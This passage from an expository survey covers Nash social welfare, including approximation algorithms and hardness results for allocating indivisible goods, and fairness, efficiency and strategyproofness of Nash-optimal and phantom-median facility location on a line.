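Feng and Li's relaxation, the configuration linear program, uses probabilities of whole bundles instead of fractions of goods. Let $y_{i,S}$ be the probability that agent $i$ receives the bundle $S$. The program is

$$\max \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_S y_{i,S} \ln u_i(S) \quad\text{where}\quad \sum_S y_{i,S} = 1 \text{ for every agent } i, \qquad \sum_i \sum_{S \ni g} y_{i,S} \le 1 \text{ for every good } g,$$

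and no probability is negative. Each agent gets one bundle, and on average each good goes to at most one agent. Because the logarithm applies to a whole bundle, a half chance of a large good no longer counts as half of the good. In the two-agent example, each agent gets the large good with probability 1/2 and the small one with probability 1/2. The objective is the average of $\ln 10{,}000$ and $\ln 1$, or $\ln 100$, which matches the true optimum. The number of variables grows exponentially with the number of goods, but Feng and Li showed how to solve the program to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

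They then turn the probabilities into an allocation, using a method that David Shmoys and Éva Tardos devised for scheduling jobs on machines. In the example with two large goods and 300 small ones, an optimal solution gives each of the three agents a large good with probability 2/3 and all the small goods with probability 1/3, so each agent receives on average 2/3 of a large good and 100 small ones. The algorithm lists each agent's fractions from most to least valuable and cuts the list into groups that each add up to one good. The first group contains 2/3 of a large good and 1/3 of a small one, and the others contain only small goods. The algorithm then matches goods to groups at random, with the fractions as probabilities, so that each agent gets exactly one good from each of its full groups.

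To bound the loss, Feng and Li imagine many copies of one agent dividing up copies of the goods. The program's probabilities describe one division, and the probabilities after the random matching describe another. In the second division, each copy of the agent gets one good from each full group, and every good in a group is worth at least as much as any good in the next. Removing the best good from one copy's bundle therefore leaves it worth no more than any other copy's bundle, so the division is EF1. Since the copies have identical valuations, the geometric mean of their utilities falls by a factor of at most $e^{1/e}$, and the expected logarithm of the agent's utility falls by at most $1/e$.

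This bound holds for each agent separately, so it also applies when agents have different weights. Weighted Nash welfare is $\prod_i u_i^{w_i}$, with positive weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. The weights can reflect unequal entitlements, for example when agents represent groups of different sizes. Equal weights of $1/n$ give the ordinary geometric mean. *Approximation Algorithms for the Weighted Nash Social Welfare* (Brown, Laddha and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier ratio that depended on how unequal the weights were and could grow as a power of the number of agents.

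In July 2026 Vignesh Viswanathan improved on the $e^{1/e}$ approximation factor for equal weights, the first improvement in more than eight years. The proof, in *A Better-than-$e^{1/e}$ Approximation Algorithm*, starts from the observation that Feng and Li's method loses the full factor only for agents that receive, on average, $1 - 1/e \approx 0.63$ of a large good and whose other goods are all far less valuable. If a substantial fraction of agents are not like this, the method already does better than $e^{1/e}$.

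Suppose nearly all agents are of this kind. If they often disagree about which goods are large, moving shares of a good from agents who find it small to agents who find it large increases expected welfare. If they mostly agree, the algorithm assigns the large goods first, then moves small goods from the agents who got a large one to the rest. In the example, once two agents have the large goods, the third should get nearly all the small ones, not just 100.

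Most of the effort goes into handling cases that almost fit this pattern. An algorithm for Nash welfare can't ignore a few difficult agents, as it can for some other objectives, because a single agent with zero utility makes the whole product zero.

Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav (2026), in *Easier, but Not Easy*, report Viswanathan's estimate that the improvement is only about $10^{-80}$. Its importance is theoretical, because it shows that $e^{1/e}$ is not a barrier for this linear program when weights are equal. Bei, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Social Welfare with Submodular Valuations*, proved that $e^{1/e}$ is a barrier when weights are unequal, because the integrality gap equals that value. For equal weights, they showed that the gap is at least $2^{1/4} \approx 1.189$, so no analysis based on this program can prove a lower ratio.

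### How close a fast algorithm can come

Euiwoong Lee showed in 2017 that guaranteeing a ratio below 1.00008 is NP-hard. Jugal Garg, Martin Hoefer and Kurt Mehlhorn soon raised this limit to $\sqrt{8/7} \approx 1.069$. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, May 2026) raised it to $\sqrt[3]{81/65} \approx 1.076$, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture.

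The conjecture concerns networks in which every node needs a label and every link specifies which label at one end goes with each label at the other. Under the conjecture, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some labeling satisfies almost every link from networks where no labeling satisfies more than a tiny fraction of the links. The conjecture is unproven, but many of the best known hardness results depend on it.

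Viswanathan's proof uses the same conflict between large and small goods that makes rounding difficult. The construction has one agent for each string of $R$ digits chosen from 0, 1 and 2. There are enough large goods for two thirds of the agents, and a large good is worth more than all the small goods together. Each small good has positive value for exactly four agents, whose strings are $a$, $b$, $a + b$ and $a + 2b$, with each digit added separately modulo 3.

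At every position, at least one of the four strings $a$, $b$, $a + b$ and $a + 2b$ has a 0. If neither $a$ nor $b$ has a 0 there, their digits are either equal, so $a + 2b$ has a 0, or different, so $a + b$ has a 0. Suppose we fix a position and give the large goods to all the agents whose digit there is not 0. Then every small good can go to an agent without a large good, and these agents can share the small goods equally.

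If the choice of who gets a large good doesn't depend mainly on one position, it behaves like a random choice. The four agents who want a given small good then all have a large one with probability $(2/3)^4 = 16/81$, so 16/81 of the small goods' value goes to agents who hardly benefit from it. The third of the agents without a large good share at most 65/81 of the value, which lowers the geometric mean by a factor of $(81/65)^{1/3}$.

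The full construction adds a little random noise, combines many such tests, and uses the positions as labels for a network. An algorithm with a ratio below 1.076 could then distinguish the two kinds of network.

The best ratio for a fast algorithm could therefore be anywhere from about 1.08 to 1.44. Approximating the minimum utility is harder still, so the product also lies between the sum and the minimum in computational difficulty. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that achieving any ratio below 2 for the minimum is NP-hard with additive valuations, and that the best known polynomial-time ratios grow with the number of agents or goods.

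These are all worst-case results, and Caragiannis and colleagues were still able to run the Nash rule on real divisions from Spliddit.

### Goods that replace or complement each other

Maximizing the sum of utilities is no longer easy when valuations are submodular, so that a good adds less to a bundle that already contains similar ones. The best possible approximation ratio for the sum is $e/(e-1) \approx 1.582$, as Chekuri and colleagues note. Garg, Kulkarni and Kulkarni (2019), in *Approximating Nash Social Welfare under Submodular Valuations through (Un)Matchings*, proved that achieving a ratio below $e/(e-1)$ for the product of utilities is NP-hard. For a fixed number of agents, they also gave an algorithm with a ratio arbitrarily close to $e/(e-1)$.

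*A constant-factor approximation algorithm for Nash Social Welfare with submodular valuations* (Li and Vondrák, 2021) gave the first constant ratio for any number of agents, 380. *Approximating Nash social welfare by matching and local search* (Garg, Husić and colleagues, 2023) reduced it to just over 4 with a much simpler algorithm. The algorithm first matches each agent with one good and sets these goods aside. It then allocates the remaining goods, moving them between agents as long as this brings enough improvement. Finally, it matches the goods it set aside to the agents again, given what each agent now has. Handling the most valuable goods separately protects agents who depend on one of them. Chekuri and colleagues' algorithm has the same three stages but uses a fractional relaxation in the second, and achieves a ratio of 5. Bei and colleagues achieve the current best ratio, just over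 3.56, for any weights. The previous ratio for arbitrary weights was 233.

Subadditive valuations are more general, requiring only that two bundles together are worth no more than the sum of their separate values. For these valuations, the ratio an algorithm can achieve depends on which questions it may ask the agents. Barman, Krishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sublinear Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare with XOS Valuations* that if the algorithm can only ask what a bundle is worth, any ratio that grows more slowly than $n$ takes exponentially many questions. In a demand query, the algorithm instead names a price for each good and asks which bundle the agent would buy. *A constant factor approximation for Nash social welfare with subadditive valuations* uses demand queries to achieve a large constant ratio when agents have equal weights. Even with two agents, a ratio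 below 2 would take exponentially many demand queries.

Unequal weights make subadditive valuations much harder to handle. In November 2026 Chen and colleagues found an algorithm whose ratio is a constant times

$$\Gamma(w) = \prod_i (n w_i)^{w_i/2}.$$

This factor is 1 when all weights are equal. With 100 agents, it is about 1.03 if half have twice the weight of the others, and 9.5 if one agent has 99% of the weight. It never exceeds $\sqrt n$. Chen and colleagues credit OpenAI's GPT models with the paper's main algorithmic ideas.

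An example with 100 goods in ten rows of ten shows why the weights matter. One special agent's utility is a tenth of the largest number of goods it gets from any single row. Each row also has nine other agents, who each want any one good from that row. The configuration linear program can give everyone a utility of 1. It gives the special agent each full row with probability 1/10, which leaves nine tenths of every good, just enough for the nine other agents in each row. But in an actual allocation, those nine agents take nine of the row's goods, so the special agent gets at most one good from each row and has a utility of 1/10.

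With equal weights, this loss lowers the geometric mean by less than 3%, because only one of the 91 agents loses a factor of 10. If the special agent has nearly all the weight, the weighted geometric mean falls by a factor close to 10. In general, grids like this one create an integrality gap proportional to $\Gamma(w)$.

Chen and colleagues also proved that, up to a constant, no algorithm that asks a polynomial number of questions can guarantee a ratio below $\Gamma(w)/\sqrt{\ln n}$, whether or not it uses a linear program. Their algorithm is therefore close to the best possible when weights are very unequal. By contrast, with submodular valuations, Bei and colleagues' ratio of 3.56 holds however unequal the weights are.

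The product is sometimes easier to approximate than the sum. Gokhale, Sagar and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating One-Sided and Two-Sided Nash Social Welfare*, consider assigning workers to firms when both sides' utilities count. They achieve a ratio of 1.33 for the product when the firms' valuations are subadditive, a ratio that is not possible for the sum.

When goods are worth more together than apart, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the maximum product of utilities within a constant factor unless P = NP. Bebchuk (2025) proved this in *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations*, using the vertex cover problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Each point in the network has three links, and the construction gives it three goods, one for each link. Each link has an agent who wants only the two goods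 that belong to that link. One more agent values only complete sets of the three goods from a single point, and each additional set multiplies its utility by a very large number $\alpha$.

The product is positive only if every link's agent gets a good, so the points whose sets are broken up must touch every link. Breaking up one more set than necessary divides the utility of the last agent, who wants complete sets, by a factor $\alpha$ whose $n$th root exceeds any chosen ratio. Any algorithm with a constant approximation ratio would therefore have to find a smallest vertex cover. The sum is easy to maximize here, by giving every good to the last agent.

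### Clear priorities and repeated goods

Restricting additive valuations can make the problem easier. Under lexicographic valuations, each good is worth more than all lower-ranked goods combined, as with values of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If two agents have these values, the best allocation gives one of them the top good and the other the rest, for a product of $8 \cdot 7 = 56$.

When agents' values differ, matching each agent to one good in the best way and then handing out the rest can give a poor allocation. Suppose one agent values three goods at 1,000, 1 and 0.99, and another values them at 1,000, 1.01 and 0.01. The matching with the highest product of values gives the first good to the first agent and the second good to the second agent. Adding the third good can then raise the product only to 1,020, whereas giving the first good to the second agent and the other two to the first agent yields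 1,990. In examples of this kind, the method can lose a factor approaching $\sqrt 2$ in the geometric mean of the agents' values.

Aggarwal and colleagues showed in August 2026 that Feng and Li's algorithm comes arbitrarily close to a ratio of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.414$ for all lexicographic valuations, with any weights. If all agents also rank the goods in the same order and have equal weights, a fast algorithm can come as close to the optimum as desired. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even then, but it takes polynomial time for any fixed number of agents.

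Course seats, work shifts and machine time often come in a few types with many identical copies. In *Maximizing p-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting*, Nguyen and Elbassioni (2026) asked how many types make an exact solution hard to find. They assume additive valuations and an input that lists only the number of copies of each type. The sum of utilities is easy to maximize for any number of types. The minimum utility is easy to maximize for two types and NP-hard for three. The geometric mean is easy to maximize for one type and NP-hard for three, and the case of two types is open. Every other power mean of order below 1 is NP-hard to maximize even with two types. For any fixed number of types, an algorithm can come as close to the optimum as desired in polynomial time.

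The table gives the best known polynomial-time approximation ratios for the geometric mean or its weighted version, omitting arbitrarily small additive terms. The limits assume P ≠ NP, except those that concern the number of queries or assume the Unique Games Conjecture.

| Valuations and weights | Best ratio | Date | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, equal weights | Just below 1.445 | July 2026 | 1.069, or 1.076 under the Unique Games Conjecture |
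| Additive, any weights | 1.445 | 2024 | Same as for equal weights |
| Lexicographic, any weights | 1.414 | August 2026 | 1.0004 |
| Additive, fixed number of item types, equal weights | As close to 1 as desired | October 2026 | Exact solution NP-hard from three types |
| Submodular, any weights | 3.56 | 2025 | 1.582 |
| Subadditive, equal weights, demand queries | A large constant | 2023 | 2, from the number of queries |
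| Subadditive, any weights, demand queries | A constant times $\Gamma(w)$ | November 2026 | A constant times $\Gamma(w)/\sqrt{\ln n}$, from the number of queries |
| Supermodular, equal weights | No constant | 2025 | Every constant ratio is NP-hard |

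## Placing a facility at the Nash optimum when locations are known

Maximizing the product of utilities is NP-hard for indivisible goods, but it is much easier for a single facility on a line, at least when the planner knows where everyone is. Moulin, who suggested this use of the product, called the optimum "neither easy to compute nor to interpret", as quoted in Lam's *Nash Welfare in the Facility Location Problem*. The optimum is in fact simple to compute, though harder to interpret. The case of two clusters of agents explains most of how it differs from the median and the midpoint.

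### One peak

An agent's utility, $u_i = 1 - |x_i - y|$, rises in a straight line as the facility approaches $x_i$ and falls in a straight line beyond it. It is therefore a concave function of $y$, and so are its logarithm and the sum

$$L(y) = \sum_i \log\bigl(1 - |x_i - y|\bigr).$$

The logarithm of the Nash product is strictly concave, so it has a single peak and there is exactly one Nash location, whereas an even number of agents can have an interval of medians. The product itself is neither concave nor convex, as Lam and colleagues point out, but it has the same single peak. *FLIGHT* (Vummintala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that total welfare is concave whenever each agent's contribution is a concave function of its displacement from the facility.

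Between agents' locations, the slope of $L$ is

$$L'(y) = \sum_{x_i > y} \frac{1}{u_i} - \sum_{x_i < y} \frac{1}{u_i}.$$

Each agent in effect pulls the facility toward itself with a force of $1/u_i$. The force is close to 1 for a nearby agent, 2 for an agent at a distance of 0.5, and 10 for an agent at a distance of 0.9. An agent at the facility resists a move in either direction with a force of 1. The Nash optimum is the point where these forces balance. If the planner maximized the sum of utilities instead, every agent would pull with a force of 1 at any distance, and the forces would balance at the median.

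To find the Nash location, a planner can check the slope of Nash welfare at the middle of the line, discard the half in the downhill direction, and repeat with the half that remains. Twenty rounds narrow the location to within a millionth of the line's length. Lam and colleagues use a different polynomial-time method, which solves a convex program on each segment between neighbouring agents.

Their method is also approximate, because the exact answer can be irrational even when all the agents' locations are fractions. With agents at 1/7, 2/7 and 6/7, the forces balance between the second and third agents, where

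$$\frac{1}{8/7 - y} + \frac{1}{9/7 - y} = \frac{1}{1/7 + y}.$$

Writing $Y = 7y$ turns this into $3Y^2 - 32Y + 55 = 0$, and the root in the right range gives $y = (16 - \sqrt{91})/21 \approx 0.308$. The median is at $2/7 \approx 0.286$, and the midpoint is at 0.5. With more agents, the equation can have degree five or higher, for which no general formula exists.

Small errors in the agents' locations shift the facility only slightly. Lam and colleagues show that if all agents move the same distance in the same direction, so does the facility, and that if one agent moves left, the facility never moves right. It follows that if no agent moves by more than $c$, the facility doesn't either. Suppose every agent first moves right by $c$, which moves the facility right by $c$. Moving each agent left from there to its actual new location can't push the facility further right, so it ends up at most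 $c$ to the right of where it started. The same argument works in the other direction. If a map misplaces each household by at most 50 metres, the facility ends up at most 50 metres from where it would be with accurate data.

### Two clusters

Suppose $k$ of the $n$ agents are at $x$ and the rest are at 0. If the facility is somewhere between them, the forces balance when

$$\frac{n-k}{1-y} = \frac{k}{1-x+y}, \quad\text{so}\quad y = x - 1 + \frac{k}{n}(2 - x).$$

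This applies when $k/n$, the share of agents at $x$, is between $(1-x)/(2-x)$ and $1/(2-x)$. The Nash location is 0 if the share is at or below the lower bound, and $x$ if it is at or above the upper bound.

Wherever the facility is between the clusters, an agent at 0 and an agent at $x$ have a combined utility of $2 - x$. The Nash location divides this in proportion to the sizes of the two clusters, so each agent at $x$ gets $(2-x)k/n$ and each agent at 0 gets $(2-x)(n-k)/n$. The only exception is when this would give each agent in the larger cluster more than 1, the maximum possible utility. The facility then goes at the larger cluster, and each agent in the smaller one gets the remaining $1 - x$.

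The table shows the effect of distance when seven agents are at 0 and three are at $x$.

| $x$ | Median | Nash location | Average | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

When the clusters are close together, all agents pull with nearly the same force, so the facility stays at the majority's location, as it does with the median. The three agents at $x$ move the facility only when $x$ exceeds $4/7 \approx 0.57$, where their combined force of $3/(1-x)$ exceeds the other seven agents' combined force of $7$.

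When the clusters are at opposite ends of the line, the formula reduces to $y = k/n$, the average of the agents' locations. The median is at whichever end has more agents, and the midpoint is at 1/2. If people vote for a tax rate of 0% or 100%, the median is the majority's choice, the midpoint is 50% however few people disagree, and the Nash location is the percentage who voted for 100%.

The Nash location generally differs from the average when some agents are not at the ends. *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (Aziz, Lam and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four agents at 0, one at 0.8 and one at 1. The average is 0.3, but the Nash location is about 0.284.

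### Outside the median and the midpoint

In all these examples the Nash location is between the median and the midpoint, or at one of them, but this is not always true. Lam and colleagues consider $k$ agents at 0, $k$ agents at 1/2 and one agent at 1. The median and the midpoint are both 1/2. For $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ the Nash location is also 1/2, but for $k = 3$ it is about 0.446.

With the facility at 1/2, each of the three agents at 0 pulls left with a force of 2, for a total of 6. The agent at 1 pulls right with a force of 2, and the three agents at 1/2 each resist the move left with a force of 1, for a total of 5, so the facility moves left. The median does not depend on how far away the agents at 0 are, and the midpoint does not depend on how many of them there are. As $k$ grows, the agent at 1 has less influence, and the Nash location approaches 1/4, halfway between the two large clusters.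 Moving the facility there from 1/2 adds only 1/4 to the total distance that people travel, since $k$ agents get closer by 1/4 and the other $k + 1$ get further away by 1/4.

Vummintala and colleagues bound how far the Nash location can be from the median. They pair the agents on either side of the median, starting with the nearest, and compare the two agents' distances from the median in each pair. The Nash location is at most half the largest difference from the median. If the two distances were equal in every pair, the agents would be symmetric about the median, so the median would be the Nash location. Moving each agent by at most half the largest difference is enough to make the distances equal, and the Nash location moves no further than the agent that moves most. In the last example the bound is 1/4, which the Nash location approaches as $k$ grows.

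The same limit applies to other objectives that treat left and right alike, including minimizing $\sum_i |y - x_i|^p$ for any $p \ge 1$. The minimizer is the median for $p = 1$ and the average for $p = 2$, and it approaches the midpoint as $p$ grows.

Vummintala and colleagues also suggest that the choice of welfare function becomes irrelevant as the number of agents increases, but their theorem shows only that, under certain assumptions, the welfare lost by using the wrong function stays within a constant factor. If 30% of the agents are at 1 and the rest are at 0, the median is 0 and the Nash location is 0.3, regardless of the number of agents.

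### Fair shares for individuals and groups

A facility location satisfies Individual Fair Share if every agent's utility is at least $1/n$. It satisfies Unanimous Fair Share if, whenever $k$ agents are at the same point, each of them has a utility of at least $k/n$, which means the facility is within $1 - k/n$ of them. Unanimous Fair Share is stronger, since setting $k = 1$ gives Individual Fair Share.

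The Nash location satisfies both. Let $u_i$ be the agents' utilities there and $v_i$ their utilities at any other location $z$. Because utility is concave in the facility's location, moving the facility a small part of the way toward $z$ gives each agent at least that part of the change from $u_i$ to $v_i$. The earlier argument for proportional fairness therefore applies, and

$$\sum_i \frac{v_i}{u_i} \le n.$$

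Let $z$ be the point that $k$ agents share. Each of them would have utility 1 with the facility at $z$, and they all have the same utility $u$ at the Nash location. Their terms alone add up to $k/u$, so $k/u \le n$ and $u \ge k/n$.

Lam and colleagues prove this differently, by moving all the other agents to the end of the line further from the group. This can only push the facility away from the group, and it leaves two clusters a distance $x$ apart. The formula then gives each member of the group a utility of at least $(2-x)k/n$, unless they already have the maximum utility of 1. This bound equals the guaranteed $k/n$ only if the clusters are at opposite ends of the line, so most groups get more than their fair share.

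The median fails even the individual test. With $k + 1$ agents at 0 and $k$ at 1, it leaves nearly half of the agents with zero utility. The midpoint passes the individual test because it gives everyone at least 1/2, but it can give large groups less than their fair share. With 99 agents at 0 and one at 1, each of the 99 gets 1/2, while Unanimous Fair Share requires at least 0.99 for each.

Neighbours rarely live at exactly the same point, so Aziz and colleagues extend the guarantee to groups spread over a stretch of length $r$. Each member of such a group of $k$ must get a utility of at least $k/n - r$. (They call this Proportional Fairness, a name that usually refers to a condition on percentage changes.) The Nash location also meets this condition. If the whole group moves to the edge of its stretch opposite the member furthest from the facility, the facility can't come closer to that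 member's original position. Unanimous Fair Share puts the facility within $1 - k/n$ of the group's new position, which is at most $r$ from the member's original one, so the member was originally at most $1 - k/n + r$ from the facility. If 60 out of 100 households live on a stretch a tenth as long as the street, each is therefore guaranteed a utility of at least 0.5.

### How much the Nash location costs

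The Nash location can give the worst-off agent much less than the midpoint would. Lam and colleagues show that the approximation ratio for the minimum utility is exactly $n/2$. For a short proof, suppose that the worst-off agent is the rightmost one, with utility $u_n$, and let $u_1$ be the leftmost agent's utility. At the Nash location, the forces to the right can't exceed those to the left, including resistance from agents at the facility. At most $n - 1$ agents are on that side, and none pulls harder than the leftmost, so

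$$\frac{1}{u_n} \le \frac{n-1}{u_1}, \quad\text{or}\quad u_1 \le (n-1)u_n.$$

At the midpoint, both outermost agents get the average of $u_1$ and $u_n$, which is therefore at most $nu_n/2$. With $n - 1$ agents at 0 and one at 1, the lone agent gets $1/n$ at the Nash location and $1/2$ at the midpoint, so the ratio is exactly $n/2$. The ratio is the same if the lone agent is anywhere between $(n-2)/(n-1)$ and 1.

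For this group of agents, no rule that satisfies Unanimous Fair Share can have a lower ratio for the minimum utility than the Nash location's $n/2$. Such a rule must give each of the $n - 1$ agents at 0 a utility of at least $(n-1)/n$, so it can't put the facility further right than $1/n$.

Much less total utility is at stake. If a fraction $r$ of the agents is at 1, with $r \le 1/2$, and the rest are at 0, the average utility is $1 - r$ at the median and $r^2 + (1-r)^2$ at the Nash location. The ratio

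$$\frac{1-r}{r^2 + (1-r)^2}$$

is largest at $r = 1 - 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.293$, where it equals $(\sqrt2 + 1)/2 \approx 1.207$. Ten agents with three at 1 come very close to this, with a total of 7 at the median and 5.8 at the Nash location.

Lam and colleagues also prove that the ratio never exceeds 2, because the Nash location always gives a total of at least $n/2$ and no location can give more than $n$. They left open where the worst case lies between 1.207 and 2, and Aziz and colleagues list the same range. A short argument, found in neither paper, shows that the worst case is 1.207.

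Let $z$ be any location at a distance $t$ to the left of the Nash location $y$, let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the agents' utilities at $y$ and $z$, and let $c = (\sqrt2 - 1)/2$. An agent to the left of $y$ gains at most $t$ from a move to $z$, so

$$v_i \le u_i + t \le (1+c)u_i + \frac{t^2}{4c\,u_i}.$$

The second inequality holds because the right side exceeds $u_i + t$ by $(2cu_i - t)^2/(4cu_i)$, which is never negative. An agent at $y$ or to its right loses exactly $t$, and

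$$v_i = u_i - t \le (1+c)u_i - \frac{t^2}{4c\,u_i}.$$

This inequality holds whenever $t$ is between 0 and $u_i$, and the value of $c$ makes the two sides equal at $t = u_i$. Since $v_i$ can't be negative, $t$ is never larger than $u_i$. Adding up over all agents gives

$$\sum_i v_i \le (1+c)\sum_i u_i + \frac{t^2}{4c}\left(\sum_{x_i < y}\frac{1}{u_i} - \sum_{x_i \ge y}\frac{1}{u_i}\right).$$

The bracket is the total force to the left minus the total force to the right. It can't be positive at the Nash location, because then moving left would raise the product. So the total utility at $z$ is at most $1 + c = (\sqrt2+1)/2$ times the total utility at $y$. By symmetry, the same bound holds for locations to the right, so it holds for the median.

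This is also the best that any rule with Unanimous Fair Share can guarantee for groups of every size. When all agents are at 0 or 1, Unanimous Fair Share requires $y \ge k/n$ for the $k$ agents at 1 and $y \le k/n$ for the $n - k$ agents at 0. As Aziz and colleagues point out, the facility must be at the average, so every such rule has the same loss in these cases.

| Rule | Ratio for the sum | Worst case for the sum | Ratio for the minimum | Worst case for the minimum |
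|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | None | Unbounded | Two agents at 0, one at 1 |
| Nash location | 1.207 | About 29% of agents at one end, the rest at the other | $n/2$ | One agent at one end, the rest at the other |
| Midpoint | $2 - 2/n$ | One agent at one end, the rest at the other | 1 | None |

The midpoint's ratio for the sum is $2 - 2/n$. If the outermost agents are a distance $R$ apart, their combined travel is at least $R$ wherever the facility is, so the total utility is at most $n - R$. At the midpoint nobody travels more than $R/2$, so the total utility is at least $n - nR/2$. The ratio of these bounds is largest at $R = 1$, where it equals $2 - 2/n$. With three or more agents, the Nash location therefore has a better guarantee for the sum than the midpoint does.

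The midpoint can also have a much lower product of utilities than the Nash location. With 99 agents at 0 and one at 1, its product is smaller by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{27}$. The geometric mean is smaller by a factor of only 1.89, and this factor never exceeds 2 because the midpoint gives every agent a utility of at least 1/2.

### Why the top utility is 1

These ratios would be different if they compared distances instead of utilities. With three of ten agents at 1, the Nash location gives 17% less total utility than the median but increases total distance by 40%, from 3 to 4.2. A planner who cares about distance still can't multiply distances directly, because a single zero makes the whole product zero, which Walsh calls the "drowning effect". Each distance has to be subtracted from some other quantity first, and the choice of that quantity affects the result.

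Suppose each agent's utility is $a - |x_i - y|$, so that $a$ is the utility of having the facility next door and also the distance at which it becomes useless. With a fraction $r$ of the agents at 1 and the rest at 0, the forces balance at

$$y = 1 - a + r(2a - 1),$$

or the Nash location is at an end if this falls outside the line. For $r = 0.3$, this gives the following locations.

| Top utility $a$ | Nash location |
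|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 1.75 or more | 0 |

As $a$ rises, differences in distance become small relative to everyone's utility, so the facility moves to the median because all agents have nearly equal influence on its location. As $a$ falls toward 1/2, the facility has to be near the midpoint for everyone to have positive utility. The Nash location can therefore be almost anywhere between the utilitarian and egalitarian optima, depending on how far people are willing to travel.

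One argument for $a = 1$ is that it is the only value for which the Nash location is always the average when all agents are at the ends. Unanimous Fair Share, stated in terms of distance, requires the average in these cases, so the Nash location satisfies it only when $a = 1$.

However, that condition also depends on the length of the line. Suppose two people live at one end of a one-kilometre street and one lives at the other end. The Nash location is a third of a kilometre from the pair. If the council extends the street by an empty kilometre beyond the third person, the three locations become 0, 0 and 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Nash location moves to the pair's end. The third person's walk increases from two-thirds of a kilometre to a full kilometre, although nobody has moved. This dependence is easier to defend when the ends of the line have a meaning, as with tax rates of 0%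 and 100%, than when they are just the ends of a road.

Lam and colleagues mention a variant of Moulin's second scale, which sets each agent's utility to 0 at its worst point on the line. The variant also sets each agent's utility to 1 at its own location. Agents in the middle then lose utility twice as fast as agents at the ends, so they get twice the weight when the planner maximizes the sum of utilities. The Nash location, however, is the same as on Moulin's scale.

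The average of the agents' locations avoids the problem of the empty kilometre. According to Aziz and colleagues, it also satisfies Unanimous Fair Share and has the same limit of 1.207 for total utility. It also meets a stricter standard they describe, which measures distances against the length $R$ of the stretch where agents live instead of the whole line. For $k$ of the $n$ agents who share a location, the facility must be within $R(1 - k/n)$ of them. The Nash location can fail this test. With seven agents at 0 and three at 1/2, the Nash location is 0, so the three agents are 1/2 away from the facility, which is more than the 0.35 allowed.

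The average is also easier to compute and explain, so the case for using Nash welfare is weaker for locating a facility on a line than for allocating goods. The Nash location's main advantage over the average is that it compromises less when people live close together and a compromise would add more travel for the majority than it would save the minority. In the same example, people travel a total of 1.5 to the Nash location and 2.1 to the average.

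## Placing a facility when agents may lie

A planner who doesn't know where people live has to ask them, and both the Nash location and the average give people reasons to exaggerate. To get honest answers, the planner has to choose from a much smaller set of mechanisms. The median is one of them and maximizes the sum of utilities, but it can leave Nash welfare at zero. Others always come within about 8% of the best possible geometric mean, and no deterministic mechanism in the set can guarantee a smaller gap.

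### Exaggerating to move the facility

If two agents are at 0 and 1/2, the second can gain by claiming to be at 1, and the same kind of lie also works in larger groups. An agent that reports a more distant location appears to have a lower utility, so maximizing Nash welfare moves the facility closer to that location.

Suppose seven agents are at 0 and three are at 0.8, which puts the Nash location at 0.16. If one of the three claims to be at 1, the facility moves to about 0.23, and if all three do, it moves to 0.3. The seven agents at 0 can't exaggerate in the other direction because they are already at the end of the line. Agents can also manipulate the average location, which the same three lies move from 0.24 to 0.3.

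### Medians with phantoms

In 1980 Hervé Moulin found a whole family of mechanisms that, like the median, do not reward exaggeration. A phantom median adds $n - 1$ fixed points, called phantoms, to the $n$ reported locations and puts the facility at the median of all $2n - 1$ points:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \text{median}(x_1, \dots, x_n, p_1, \dots, p_{n-1}), \qquad 0 \le p_1 \le \dots \le p_{n-1} \le 1.$$

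The planner chooses the phantoms before seeing any reports. The mechanism is strategyproof wherever they are because, as with the median, a lie can only move the facility further from the agent who tells it. It is also Pareto efficient, because there are fewer phantoms than agents, so the facility is always between the two outermost agents.

Moulin proved that every deterministic mechanism that is anonymous, Pareto efficient and strategyproof is a phantom median. His proof allows agents to have any single-peaked preferences, so some may prefer travelling a long way left to a short way right. Aziz and colleagues credit Jordi Massó and Inés Moreno de Barreda with showing in 2011 that the result also holds when agents care only about distance. This needed a separate proof because such agents have fewer possible reasons to lie, so more mechanisms might have been strategyproof.

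Moulin thought of the phantoms as society's votes, according to *Proportionality-based Fairness and Strategyproofness in the Facility Location Problem* (Aziz, Lam and colleagues, 2021). Agents who all agree on a location outvote society, so society's votes decide the location only when the agents disagree.

The phantoms have a simple meaning when all agents are at the ends of the line. If $k$ agents are at 1 and the rest are at 0, the $n - k$ agents at 0 and the first $k$ phantoms make up the first $n$ points, so the facility goes to $p_k$. The planner therefore only has to decide how to compromise in each of these polarized cases, and those decisions determine the facility's location in every other case. Four ways to place the phantoms are:

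- The median has about half of its phantoms at 0 and the rest at 1.
- The Constrained Median has about half of them at $1/n$ and the rest at $1 - 1/n$.
- The Uniform Phantom mechanism spaces them evenly, at $1/n, 2/n, \dots, (n-1)/n$.
- MidOrNearest has all of them at 1/2. It puts the facility at 1/2 if there are agents on both sides of that point, and otherwise at the agent nearest to it.

With seven agents at 0 and three at 1, these mechanisms put the facility at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

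### A ratio of 2 that is also exponential

The median can leave an agent with zero utility, so its approximation ratio for Nash welfare is unbounded in both forms. Any phantom median with a phantom at 0 or 1 has the same problem in one of the polarized cases.

Lam and colleagues considered MidOrNearest as a way to handle agents who may lie, but they also proved that no deterministic strategyproof mechanism has a constant approximation ratio for Nash welfare, measured as the product of utilities. Walsh later showed that MidOrNearest has a ratio of 2 for the $n$th root of that product, so both results are correct.

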